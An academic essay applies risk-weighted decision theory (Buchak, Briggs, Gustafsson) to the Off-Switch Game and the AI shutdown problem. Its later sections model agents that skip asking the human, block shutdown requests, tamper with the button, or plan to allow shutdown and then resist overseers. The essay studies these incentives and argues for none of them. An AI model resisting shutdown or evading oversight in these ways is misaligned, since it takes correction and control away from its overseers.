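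The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if something random like lightning operated the switch, waiting would only mix U with 0, and Eulalie would do at least as well by picking the better of the two. Eulalie must also be uncertain about U, because an agent that is sure of U gains nothing by asking and loses something if the human might answer wrongly.

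### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

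The proof multiplies the probability of each possible piece of evidence by each act's expected utility given that evidence. The table gives these products for a version of the hotel example in which Neth makes the assistant more confident, with utilities spread evenly from −10 to 90.

| | She would approve (90%) | She would reject (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.1 × −5 = −0.5 | 40 |
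| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |

Looking before choosing lets an agent pick the best entry in each column instead of committing to one row. The sum of those best entries is never smaller than the total of any one row. The theorem assumes that looking costs nothing, that it doesn't change the available acts or their utilities, and that the agent is certain to update its probabilities in the standard way. It also assumes that an act's value is the sum of its entries, which is true for Eulalie but not for Rhoda.

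### Neth's argument

Asking the traveller is a way of learning about her preferences, so this gap is why Neth doubts that REU agents would always defer. He says they sometimes avoid information because they give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence, which is also the explanation given in Buchak (2010), *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, define evidence as misleading in the practical sense if it leads someone to an act that turns out worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The chance of being guided to a better act always makes up for this risk for Eulalie, but it may not for an agent that prefers safe options.

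Neth accepts that one could reasonably tell designers to avoid building such agents, but notes that many people are sensitive to risk themselves and might want an AI system that acts for them to share their attitude.

### A human who is always right

Neth's argument doesn't apply to the original game. If the human always judges correctly, deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. In every state, this is at least as good as both acting and switching off. REU agents respect statewise dominance, so they are all willing to defer, and they all strictly prefer to defer if the action might help and might also do harm. The same is true of the infinitely cautious agents that Easwaran describes, because his rule satisfies stochastic dominance.

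The hotel example gives the same result. When utilities are spread evenly over a range, Buchak's formula puts Rhoda's value a third of the way up, Eulalie's halfway and the risk-seeking agent's two thirds. For the range from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 23.3 to Rhoda, 40 to Eulalie and 56.7 to the risk-seeking agent. Deferring to an infallible traveller raises these values to 24.3, 40.5 and 56.9. Rhoda gains the most because deferring removes the bad bookings, which she weights most heavily.

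In *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, Schlee (1990) proved a more general result about the theory that preceded REU. Perfect information never has negative value to agents who follow that theory, but imperfect information may. So an REU agent's reluctance to defer has to come from the human's answers being partial or misleading.

### Answers that are true but partial

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a small example in which an agent with Rhoda's risk function refuses free, truthful evidence.

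| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With no evidence, Rhoda values A at 0.28 and B at 0.14, so she chooses A. If she learns that state 3 is ruled out, she switches to B, which she then values at 1.22, against 1.11 for A. If she learns that state 3 is the true one, both options give 0. Looking first therefore gives her the same results as choosing B, which she values less than A, so she would rather not look. The evidence is true, but it doesn't distinguish state 1 from state 2. If she could learn the exact state, she would get 2, 4 or 0, which she values at 0.72 overall, so she would look.

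A perfectly rational human may still have only some of the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

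| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has the new system, and the pair average 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. So even an expected utility maximiser sometimes bypasses a rational human. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less.

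Caution can lead the assistant to switch itself off instead of running old-system code, but it doesn't lead the assistant to ask the user. Running the code gives an even chance of 3 or −1, which Rhoda values at exactly 0, the same as switching off. A slightly more cautious agent would switch itself off. Neither would ask, because under the user's policy asking can only lead to 0 or −1.

When knowledge is partial, the human and the agent can also disagree about risk. Suppose that all anyone can find out about a plan is that it has an even chance of 60 or −40. A human who maximises expected utility would approve it, but Rhoda values it at −15 and would rather switch herself off than ask. If the plan instead has an even chance of 40 or −60, the human would reject it, but the risk-seeking agent values it at 10.7 and would go ahead without asking. This second disagreement seems more worrying,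 since the agent bypasses the human precisely because it expects her to say no.

### A human who makes mistakes

People also give wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off-switch. In their model of a fallible human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary patterns of human error and arbitrary beliefs, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This holds for a robot that maximizes expected utility, but five statistics would not generally be enough for Rhoda, whose valuation depends on the whole distribution of outcomes.

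Neth uses a simpler model in which the traveller gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, e, whatever is at stake. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. With utilities from −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e to Eulalie, who therefore books without asking if e is above about 1.2%.

Neth works this out only for an expected utility maximiser. By Buchak's formula, deferring is worth

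24.3 × (1 − e)² − e + e²/30

to Rhoda, which falls below the 23.3 she gets from booking when e is about 2.0%. The risk-seeking agent stops deferring at about 0.9%.

| | Rhoda | Eulalie | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 23.3 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Defer, no errors | 24.3 | 40.5 | 56.9 |
| Defer, 1.5% errors | 23.6 | 39.9 | 56.5 |
| Defer, 5% errors | 21.9 | 38.5 | 55.5 |
| Error rate above which it won't defer | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

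So in Neth's own example, caution makes an agent *more* willing to defer. At an error rate of 1.5%, deferring cuts the chance of a bad stay from 10% to 0.15%, but it also lowers the chance of a good stay from 90% to about 88.7%. Most of the traveller's mistakes lose her a good booking and leave her at 0, which is still better than the bad stays that Rhoda most wants to avoid.

The difference between the agents is modest, however, and all three thresholds shrink as the assistant becomes more confident. If utilities run from −1 to 99, Eulalie defers only if the error rate is below about 0.010%, and Rhoda only if it is below about 0.015%. Neth's broader criticism therefore applies to both agents. The Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly in advance. But if the human can be wrong, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about those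 preferences, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify.

### Binding answers and advice

In a footnote, Neth distinguishes two meanings of "deferring". The traveller's answer might be binding, so that the assistant carries it out automatically, or it might be advice that the assistant hears before making its own choice. The distinction makes no difference in the original game, because the assistant would not want to overrule an infallible human.

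The thresholds above apply to binding answers. If the answer is only advice, Eulalie is always willing to hear it, as Good's theorem requires. But above an error rate of 1.2%, she books regardless of what the traveller says.

Rhoda behaves differently. After hearing a rejection, she thinks a bad stay is much more likely, and she obeys unless the error rate is above about 6.9%. Between 2.0% and 6.9%, she would obey a rejection if she heard one, but she prefers booking at once to asking and then obeying. If she can predict her own reaction, she will therefore avoid asking. At an error rate of 5%, she would accept a loss of nearly 1.5 units on every outcome so as not to hear the traveller's answer. This is the aversion to information that Neth describes, and it turns up in his own example once the agent has Rhoda's attitude to risk. (Briggs builds a similar case, of an agent that pays to avoid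 information, into an objection to REU as a whole.)

The risk-seeking agent has the opposite problem. It prefers a binding answer to no answer at any error rate up to 0.9%. If the answer is only advice, it overrides a rejection at any error rate above about 0.03%, because it gives so much weight to the chance that the traveller made a mistake and the stay would be excellent. Making the human's answer binding would help with this agent, but not with Rhoda at error rates between 2.0% and 6.9%, since she already obeys any answer she hears and the difficulty is getting her to ask.

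Rhoda's aversion disappears if she can adopt a plan and be certain of sticking to it. Ye argues that any agent who is sure to follow the plan that looked best beforehand should welcome more evidence, even if the agent doesn't follow expected utility theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow agree that such agents can accept free evidence, though they call this somewhat trivial. In the hotel example, committing to a plan doesn't make Rhoda defer. With a 5% error rate, her best plan is to book no matter what the traveller says, so she wouldn't object to asking but would ignore the answer.

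### When stopping is the dangerous option

In the hotel example, a rejection leaves the traveller at 0, well above the worst result of booking. In other cases, stopping can do harm. Suppose the archive agent is halfway through unrolling a brittle scroll. If it carries on alone, the result is certain to be 50. If it defers to an archivist, there is a 95% chance that her advice raises the result to 60, and a 5% chance that she mistakenly halts the operation at a delicate moment and the scroll tears, which gives −50.

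Eulalie values deferring at 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × −50 = 54.5, so she defers. Rhoda values it at −50 + 0.95² × 110 = 49.3, so she carries on alone. The risk-seeking agent values deferring the most, at 57.2.

The error thresholds now come in the reverse order. Rhoda defers only if the chance of a mistaken halt is below about 4.7%, Eulalie if it is below 9.1%, and the risk-seeking agent if it is below 17.4%. The agents are the same as in the hotel case, but a different option now has the worst possible outcome. A designer who made an agent more cautious to make it more deferential would succeed in the hotel case but make it less deferential in the scroll case. Cases like the scrolls may well include many of the situations in which people would worry about an agent ignoring them, such as running a power grid or assisting in surgery, where an interruption can itself do damage.

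### A shutdown request as evidence

So far the agent has had to decide whether to ask. In Thorstad's version of Thornley's model, people first ask the agent to stop, and their request is a sign that carrying on could end in catastrophe. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

Thorstad gives no figures, so suppose that carrying on yields 100 if all goes well and −1000 if there is a catastrophe, and that stopping yields 0. Suppose also that a shutdown request raises the agent's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 5%.

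| | Rhoda | Eulalie | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, before the request | 78.1 | 89 | 94.5 |
| Carry on, after the request | −7.3 | 45 | 72.1 |
| Probability of catastrophe above which it stops | 4.7% | 9.1% | 17.4% |

All three carry on before the request, but only Rhoda stops after it. Here carrying on risks the worst outcome, so caution makes the agent easier to shut down.

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how often people raise false alarms. If people always give a warning when the danger is real, Rhoda heeds it as long as they also give one on fewer than about 21% of safe occasions. The limit is about 10% for Eulalie and about 5% for the risk-seeking agent.

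But as in the hotel example, Rhoda may want to stop the requests from reaching her. Suppose people always warn of a real danger, which has a 1% probability, and also give false alarms on about 19% of safe occasions. A request then arrives 20% of the time and raises the probability of danger to 5%. If Rhoda hears these requests and obeys them, she has an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 0, which she values at 64. If she never hears them, she carries on, which she values at 78.1. Before any request arrives, she would therefore give up as much as 14 units to block them. She has this incentive at any false-alarm rate between about 11% and 21%. Eulalie has no reason to block the requests because she would ignore them anyway.

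An agent that complies with shutdown requests may thus have an incentive to prevent people from making them. Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to do this. Testing such an agent by asking it to shut down would not reveal this incentive, because the agent would comply every time.

### An agent that doesn't care about the warning

Thorstad's point also assumes that the agent cares about the harm the human is warning it of. The −1000 in the example is the *agent's* utility for the catastrophe. If the archive agent cares only about pages, and the danger is to the archivists, the only bad thing it learns about the afternoon from a request is that someone is more likely to press the button.

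A request gives such an agent a reason to tamper. Suppose a request raises the probability of a press from 10% to 60% in the case of the repaired scanner, where a press loses 100 pages. The gain from blocking the button completely then rises from 19 to 84 pages for Rhoda, from 10 to 60 for Eulalie, and from about 5 to 37 for the risk-seeking agent.

Thorstad accepts that his argument would fail for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He replies that anyone who expects such agents has to defend that assumption, which is much stronger than saying that agents will sometimes do what we don't want. He writes that his dog is not perfectly obedient either, "but he will not eat me". He also argues that an agent which cares about respecting people's wishes would mind ignoring a request, whatever the consequences. This seems a fair reply to the claim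 that shutdown resistance is likely, but it is less help to a designer who wants an off-button in case the agent's values turn out to be wrong.

In one of Carey's examples, going ahead is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, depending on a fact that only she knows. Because the programmers made a sign error, the agent thinks the two possibilities are worth 2 and 54. When she tells it to shut down, it correctly infers that the second possibility holds, but concludes that going ahead is worth 54. By the agent's figures, going ahead is better than shutting down in both states, so statewise dominance requires every REU agent with that error to ignore her, however risk-averse it is.

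## Briggs's objection: risk-weighted agents choose dominated plans

At some rates of false alarm, Rhoda would give up utility to avoid hearing a shutdown request that she would obey. In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Briggs uses behaviour of this kind to argue that an agent can follow REU theory and still be irrational, because REU agents sometimes choose dominated plans. A plan is a series of choices over time, and it is dominated if some alternative gives a better outcome in every state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject the Sure-Thing Principle.

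As Buchak restates it, the argument has two premises:

1. REU theory sometimes permits an agent to choose a plan that another available plan dominates.
2. Choosing a plan that another available plan dominates is irrational.

If both are true, an agent can obey REU theory perfectly and still be irrational. Buchak added the word "available". Buying a baseball ticket with a dollar-off coupon is better than buying it without one, wherever the buyer sits, but someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

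The argument needs a series of choices because Rhoda never picks a dominated option in a single choice, even when she is offered several bets at once, as long as she considers them together. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 5*, gives an example with two flips of a fair coin. A large bet pays $100 for each head, and Rhoda, who values every dollar equally, would pay up to $62.50 for it. Two small bets each pay $100 for a head, one on the first flip and one on the second, and she would pay up to $25 for each. The most she would pay for a bet is not the least she would sell it for, so these prices don't imply that she would buy the large bet for $62 and sell the small ones for $26 each, losing $10 for certain. If she already held the large bet, she would want at least $62.50 for selling the two small ones, since together they cancel it out.

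### Three ways of choosing over time

Briggs's lecture defines three methods that an agent might use when it has several choices to make:

- *Naive choice*: at each point, take the action that belongs to the plan you now like best, without asking whether you will carry out the rest of it.
- *Sophisticated choice*: work out what you will prefer at the last choice, assume that you will act on that preference, and reason backwards to the present.
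- *Resolute choice*: pick the plan you like best at the start and keep to it, whatever you come to prefer later.

Eulalie does equally well with any of these methods, because learning which part of a lottery she is in never makes her regret the plan she preferred at the start. Rhoda's preferences can reverse, as they do with the Allais lotteries. Before the draw, she prefers L1, which pays 1000 for certain, to L2, which pays 0 on ticket 1, 2000 on tickets 2 to 11 and 1000 on the rest. L2 is worth 990.1 to her. If she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, L2 is worth about 1653 to her and she prefers it to L1. Both of Briggs's problems depend on this reversal.

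### Problem 1: a change of mind

Rhoda chooses between L1 and L2+, which is L2 with one extra unit of utility (a util) on every ticket. She then hears whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, and she chose L1, she may switch to L2 without the extra util.

Naive Rhoda takes L1, planning to keep it, because L1 is worth 1000 and L2+ only 991.1. But if the ticket is between 1 and 11, she then prefers L2 and switches.

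| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What naive Rhoda gets | 0 | 2000 | 1000 |
| What L2+ would have given her | 1 | 2001 | 1001 |

She ends up one util worse off on every ticket than if she had taken L2+ at the start. The loss could be larger, since she would turn down L2 with any bonus below 9.9 utils. (Briggs's lecture sets the prizes at 10 and 20 instead of 1000 and 2000. The bonus would then have to be below 0.099.)

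Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that if she takes L1 she will switch to L2, so she takes L2+. Resolute Rhoda takes L1 and refuses to switch, which gives her 1000 on every ticket. No available plan dominates either result.

### Problem 2: avoiding information

Rhoda now has to choose between plain L1 and plain L2, but she can decide when to choose. She gets an extra util, whichever she chooses, only if she waits until she has heard whether the ticket is between 1 and 11.

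Sophisticated Rhoda predicts that she would choose L2+ if she heard that the ticket was between 1 and 11. Waiting would therefore get her L2+, which is worth 991.1, so she prefers to choose L1 at once, which is worth 1000. But she could have waited, collected the util and still chosen L1, which would have given her 1001 on every ticket. As in Problem 1, she would give up any bonus below 9.9 utils.

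Naive Rhoda waits, because she plans to choose L1 with the bonus (L1+). But if the ticket is between 1 and 11, she then chooses L2+ instead. Resolute Rhoda also waits, and does choose L1+.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | L2 (990.1), which L2+ dominates | L2+ (991.1) |
| Sophisticated | L2+ (991.1) | L1 (1000), which L1+ dominates |
| Resolute | L1 (1000) | L1+ (1001) |

The figures in brackets are what each result is worth to Rhoda before she hears anything. Briggs says in the lecture that both problems depend on naive choice, but in a review of Buchak's book Briggs links the refusal of information to sophisticated choice. The calculation here agrees with the review. Sophisticated Rhoda's plan in Problem 2 is dominated, yet at the start she values it more than the undominated plan that naive Rhoda ends up following.

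Resolute choice avoids dominated plans in every problem of this kind. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start and follows the one with the highest REU. An improvement in every state raises REU, so a dominated plan never has the highest REU.

A risk-seeking agent can also follow a dominated plan. With r(p) = √p and a Good prize of 1030, it prefers L2 (1004.5) to L1 with an extra util (1001). When it learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, L2 is worth only about 982 to it, so a naive agent switches to L1 without the util. It ends with 1000 on every ticket when it could have had 1001. A sophisticated agent of this type would refuse the util in Problem 2, just as Rhoda does.

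Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable as a way of seeking accurate beliefs. Their argument might excuse Rhoda for not wanting to hear about the ticket, but Briggs objects that she gives up a util she could have had for certain.

### Buchak's reply: the better plan is not available

Briggs gives two reasons why choosing a dominated plan is irrational. The result is worse by Rhoda's own standards, and the choice frustrates the aim of getting the best consequences. Buchak agrees with both reasons, and so accepts that naive Rhoda is irrational. For this argument, Briggs accepts that resolute Rhoda never chooses a dominated plan. They disagree about sophisticated Rhoda in Problem 2.

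Buchak's defence is that sophisticated Rhoda cannot choose L1+ at any single time. At the start, she can choose whether to wait for the information, but not what to do after hearing it. Once she has heard it, she can choose L1, but she has already decided to wait. Since the whole plan is never one of her options, she does not turn it down.

Buchak connects this point to the reason for choosing in a sophisticated way. On one view of agency, a person is a series of "time-slices", each with its own preferences and decisions. My later self is then related to me much as another person is. I can offer her rewards, take away some of her options, or try to make her care about what I care about, but I cannot choose for her. This view explains why a sophisticated chooser treats later choices as facts to predict. On the rival view, the agent is the whole person over time and can adopt a plan in one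 decision. It would be strange for that agent to treat its own later choices as fixed while it is still deliberating, so resolute choice is the more natural method.

To test the comparison with other people, Buchak splits Rhoda into two players. The early player decides whether to wait for the information. The late player hears whether the ticket is between 1 and 11 and, if the early player waited, chooses a lottery. Both have Rhoda's attitude to risk. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, the late player will choose L2+, which she values at about 1654, over L1+ at 1001. The early player foresees this and takes L1 at once. Both get 1000, though both would have preferred the 1001 they could have had if the early player had waited and the late player had chosen L1+.

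Game theorists usually say that neither player is irrational in a case like this. Each has done the best she can given what the other will do, and neither controlled both choices. Buchak thinks the same should hold for Rhoda's time-slices if they are like separate people. Rhoda unfortunately ends up with less, but no time-slice has made a mistake.

A minority of theorists do think it irrational for two players to settle for less than they could both have had. Buchak replies that these theorists usually also think the players can agree on a pair of choices and each do her part. If that is true of Rhoda's time-slices, they should choose resolutely, and she will get L1+. Buchak contrasts two philosophers who defend versions of resolute choice. Edward McClennen treats planning for oneself and cooperating with others as parallel problems. David Gauthier thinks they differ, because other people's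 concerns always matter, whereas a person's past concerns may stop mattering once she no longer shares them. He recommends sophisticated choice in ordinary cases and resolute choice when sophisticated choice would leave the agent worse off than necessary.

### Briggs's counter, and what both sides concede

In a passage that Buchak quotes, Briggs replies that a plan can be open to an agent even if she can't choose all of it at any single moment. Rhoda can wait for the information, and she can choose L1 after hearing it. If she does both, she gets L1+, and nothing except her own preferences prevents her from doing so.

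This fits the way people ordinarily talk about what someone can do. A student may be able to finish a degree, though she can't choose all the work it involves at any one moment. If she dropped out, we would not normally excuse her by saying that the degree was never one of her options. But the example works best if the student is one agent over several years. If her later selves are like other people, saying that she can finish the degree is more like saying that a committee can reach a decision, which some of its members may be unable to bring about however well they choose.

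Buchak concludes that supporters of expected utility theory who want to use the argument must explain why we should combine sophisticated choice with a standard that judges whole plans. The two seem to come from different views of what an agent is. Even so, Briggs and Buchak agree that nobody can consistently accept all three of these claims:

- An agent can be rational while following REU theory.
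- Rational agents make sophisticated choices.
- It is irrational to end up with a dominated plan, even if the better plan was never available at a single time.

Briggs uses the last two to reject the first, while Buchak keeps the first and gives up one of the others. An REU theorist may say that dominated plans of this kind are not irrational, or that agents should be resolute. Buchak suggests that resolute choice may be better for anyone who thinks a person's time-slices have a unity that separate people lack. Buchak considers having to choose between these two responses a real disadvantage of REU theory.

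Rhoda's preferences might still be at fault, even if she avoids acting badly on them. One could argue that a rational agent would never need to bind itself to a plan or avoid information. Buchak answers that preferring L1 to L2 does not involve preferring anything dominated. The preference leads to a dominated plan only when combined with a particular method of choosing, and the fault may lie in the method.

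### What counts as doing badly?

Both of Buchak's options have older counterparts. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes a stalemate between critics of the argument from choices over time. Teddy Seidenfeld and others say the better course is unavailable, while McClennen and others say the agent can take it by being resolute. The paper tries to end the stalemate by examining what an agent's ends include.

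If Rhoda cares about the gambles themselves, and not just their outcomes, losing a util does not prove that she has pursued her ends badly. If she cares only about outcomes, losing a util for certain is clearly a failure. But then she has no special reason to follow her later preference for L2, since it is only one way of pursuing good outcomes, and she can ignore it to carry out a better plan. In both cases, she can keep her preference for L1 over L2.

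The paper recommends the second interpretation to anyone defending a formal theory of rational choice under uncertainty. If attitudes to gambles are ends in themselves, even the least controversial principles become hard to defend, because an agent might care about something that violates them. This is a problem for an REU theorist who defends sophisticated Rhoda by appealing to how much she cares about risk, since the same defence could also apply to agents who violate those principles.

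Theorists disagree about whether rationality applies to a series of choices. In a 2024 discussion of a proposal by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, Thoma notes that the proposal requires assessing the rationality of such series directly. Thoma calls this a revision because many decision theorists think that every requirement of rationality applies at a single time. If those theorists are right, the second premise of Briggs's argument needs more support than the observation that Rhoda lost a util.

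### Should r change with new information?

Rhoda falls into both traps because she uses r(p) = p² before and after hearing about the ticket. She could avoid them if her risk function changed when new information arrived. If she became more cautious after hearing that the ticket number was between 1 and 11, she might still prefer L1, and neither trap would work.

Rhoda would have to become much more cautious to prefer L1. L2 now gives her a 10/11 chance of 2000, so L1 is better only if r(10/11) is below one half. Among functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, k would have to rise from 2 to more than about 7.3. With that function, she would value a coin flip between 0 and 100 at less than one util. If she used it for other decisions too, a small piece of news about a lottery ticket would make her extremely timid in those as well.

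Economists have studied related changes in agents who are sensitive to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues examine a rule called the generalised Bayesian update for a class of Choquet expected utility preferences, and show that an agent's attitude to ambiguity will stay the same after *any* news only if its weights have a special form. They do not discuss Briggs or Buchak's r, but we can apply the rule to Rhoda. At the start, she gives a weight of r(0.1) = 0.01 to the gain from tickets 2 to 11, and a weight of 1 − r(0.99) = 0.0199 to the loss from ticket 1. The rule compares these two weights. After she hears that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the chance of 2000 gets a weight of

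0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0199) ≈ 0.334.

L2 is then worth about 669 to her. She sticks with L1 in both of Briggs's problems, even if she chooses naively.

However, the same rule leads her to a dominated plan with the other two Allais lotteries. L3 and L4 have the same prizes as L1 and L2 on tickets 1 to 11, but give 0 on tickets 12 to 100. Suppose she can choose between L4 and an improved L3 that gives one extra util on every ticket. She chooses L4, because it is worth 20 to her and the improved L3 is worth 13.1. When she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the updated weight makes L4 worth 669 and plain L3 worth 1000, so she switches to plain L3 if she can. She then ends up with one util less on every ticket than the improved L3 would have given her.

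No other rule for updating r can solve this if it uses only the old r and what Rhoda has learned. In both cases she hears the same news and the remaining lotteries offer the same prizes, so she will make the same choice. But at the start she wanted the safe lottery in one case and the risky one in the other. To carry out both plans, she would have to let r depend on what she would have received on tickets 12 to 100, although she now knows none of those tickets came up.

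Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, describes a similar conflict for ambiguity-sensitive preferences. They must violate either dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to keep preferring its original plan as information arrives, or consequentialism, which requires it to ignore outcomes that can no longer happen. Rhoda cannot satisfy both by changing r. If r depends on outcomes that can no longer happen, she makes the same choices as resolute Rhoda, but she now *prefers* to carry out the plan.

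### Money pumps that work on sophisticated agents

The same dispute arises over Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that corresponds most closely to the Sure-Thing Principle. Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are combined with the same chance of a third lottery. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that agents who violate Independence are irrational because an exploiter could inflict a sure loss on them. Naive agents are easy to exploit, but Gustafsson's argument concerns agents that reason backwards from their future choices.

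We can put numbers on Gustafsson's scheme for the Allais preferences by using Rhoda's values. She starts with a gamble that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer her L4 in exchange for L3, or L1 in exchange for L2, for a fee of 5 utils. She would accept either offer:

- After heads, L4 minus the fee is worth 15 to her and L3 is worth 12.1.
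- After tails, L1 minus the fee is worth 995 and L2 is worth 990.1.

Before the toss, the exploiter offers to go away for 1 util. Rhoda's original gamble gives her a 5% chance of 2000, a 50% chance of 1000 and a 45% chance of nothing, which she values at 305. If she trades after the toss, her chances are the same but she will have paid 5 utils, so the gamble is worth 300. Paying 1 util now leaves her with 304. She foresees that she will trade if she gets the chance, so she pays the exploiter to leave. She could have kept the 305 by refusing every offer.

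This is close to Problem 2, since Rhoda pays to protect herself from her own later choice, but here she gives up something she already has, while in Problem 2 she turns down a bonus. Gustafsson thinks this difference matters because paying for what one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality, whereas passing up a sure benefit is not by itself, since even an agent with sensible preferences must do so in some infinite series of offers. But Problem 2 can easily be turned into a case of exploitation, and Briggs's review describes a version in which a bookmaker makes the agent pay not to learn the information.

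Gustafsson's argument also assumes that refusing every offer was an available plan, so Buchak can reply as before that Rhoda could refuse the exploiter's first offer but could not, at that point, make herself refuse the later ones. The argument further assumes that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Rhoda's preferences would then count as irrational even if she never meets an exploiter.

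### Is it rational to be resolute?

Resolute Rhoda would not pay the exploiter to leave. At the start, her favorite plan is to keep L3 after heads and trade L2 for L1 after tails. This plan is worth about 306.5 to her, and no available plan dominates it. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) counts money pumps and paying to avoid information as examples of dominated plans, and agrees that resolute choice avoids them. It mainly questions whether an agent is psychologically able to keep to a plan that it no longer likes. Sophisticated choice is more credible here because it never relies on the agent later doing something that the agent will not want to do.

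Gustafsson argues that resolute choice would be irrational even for an agent that could manage it. In Problem 1, resolute Rhoda learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11 and keeps L1, a sure 1000, though she now values L2 at 1653. If she still prefers L2, all things considered, she is choosing against her own preference. The plan's benefits were a reason to adopt it at the start, but they do not make L1 the better option now.

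Rhoda could instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants L2. Gustafsson says this concedes the point, because if she must abandon her preferences to avoid exploitation, there was something wrong with them. It also doesn't help to say that the plan makes her *unable* to switch, since people can break their plans. An agent that could remove its later options would also face a different problem, with an extra choice at the start that might have its own drawbacks.

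Finally, Rhoda might care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. She would then prefer "1000 and keeping to the plan" to "L2 and breaking it". Gustafsson finds this irrational too, because her reasons for the plan no longer hold and having once adopted it gives her no new reason to follow it. This is a substantive claim about what a rational agent may care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges a purely formal decision theory would not make. Many people do seem to value being someone who does what they set out to do.

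The objection to choosing against one's present preference is harder to answer, but it depends on judging Rhoda by what she wants at the moment of choice, while the charge of exploitation depends on judging her by the whole series of choices. Buchak asks supporters of expected utility theory to justify using both standards. They could appeal to one of Gustafsson's principles, that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality and none of the individual choices is at fault, then the agent's beliefs or preferences must be. Rhoda can therefore choose correctly at every moment and still have irrational preferences. A defender of the time-slice view would reply that no requirement applies to the series, so there is no violation to blame on her preferences.

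## An agent that changes its mind about the button

An agent with a shutdown button plans before it knows whether anyone will press the button, and it may have to act on those plans after it finds out. Briggs's two problems require only this gap between planning and acting, so we can turn them into shutdown cases by replacing the lottery tickets with overseers. We derived the shutdown versions and their figures from Buchak's formula, not from a published source.

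### Planning to allow shutdown, then resisting

Suppose there is an 11% chance that the overseers will move to press the button today (event E). If they don't, the agent ends the day with 1000 utils. If they do, it sees them coming and can either allow the shutdown or resist. Allowing the shutdown also yields 1000, perhaps because the designers compensate the agent for stopping. Resisting has a 10/11 chance of success and yields 2000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

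| | Rhoda, beforehand | Rhoda, after E | Eulalie, beforehand | Eulalie, after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Resist | 990.1 | 1652.9 | 1090 | 1818.2 |

Eulalie plans to resist shutdown and does. Rhoda prefers a plan of allowing it, but once the overseers are on their way, she prefers to resist. Beforehand, she gives the small chance of losing 1000 about twice as much weight as the larger chance of gaining 1000. After E, she gives the gain a weight of 0.826 and the loss only 0.174.

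Naive Rhoda sincerely plans to allow the shutdown and then resists it. Sophisticated Rhoda knows from the start that she will resist, so she values her situation at 990.1 utils. Resolute Rhoda allows the shutdown, even though she values resisting at 653 utils more than allowing it when the moment comes.

This change of mind happens only if a press is fairly unlikely. With these payoffs, Rhoda plans to allow a shutdown if the chance of E is below about 22%. Above that, she plans to resist from the start.

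### Paying to give up the power to resist

Sophisticated Rhoda would give up as much as 9.9 utils to lose the power to resist, since she would then be sure of 1000. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) lists ways for an agent to hold its future self to a decision, such as leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment, or having itself tied to the mast like Ulysses. Rhoda could ask her overseers for a lock, and they would presumably supply it without asking for anything in return. In Thornley's Third Theorem, by contrast, a patient agent gives up utility early so that it can manipulate the button later.

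The lock would have to be strong, because Rhoda would give up at most 9.9 utils to install it, but after E she would give up as many as 652.9 utils to break it.

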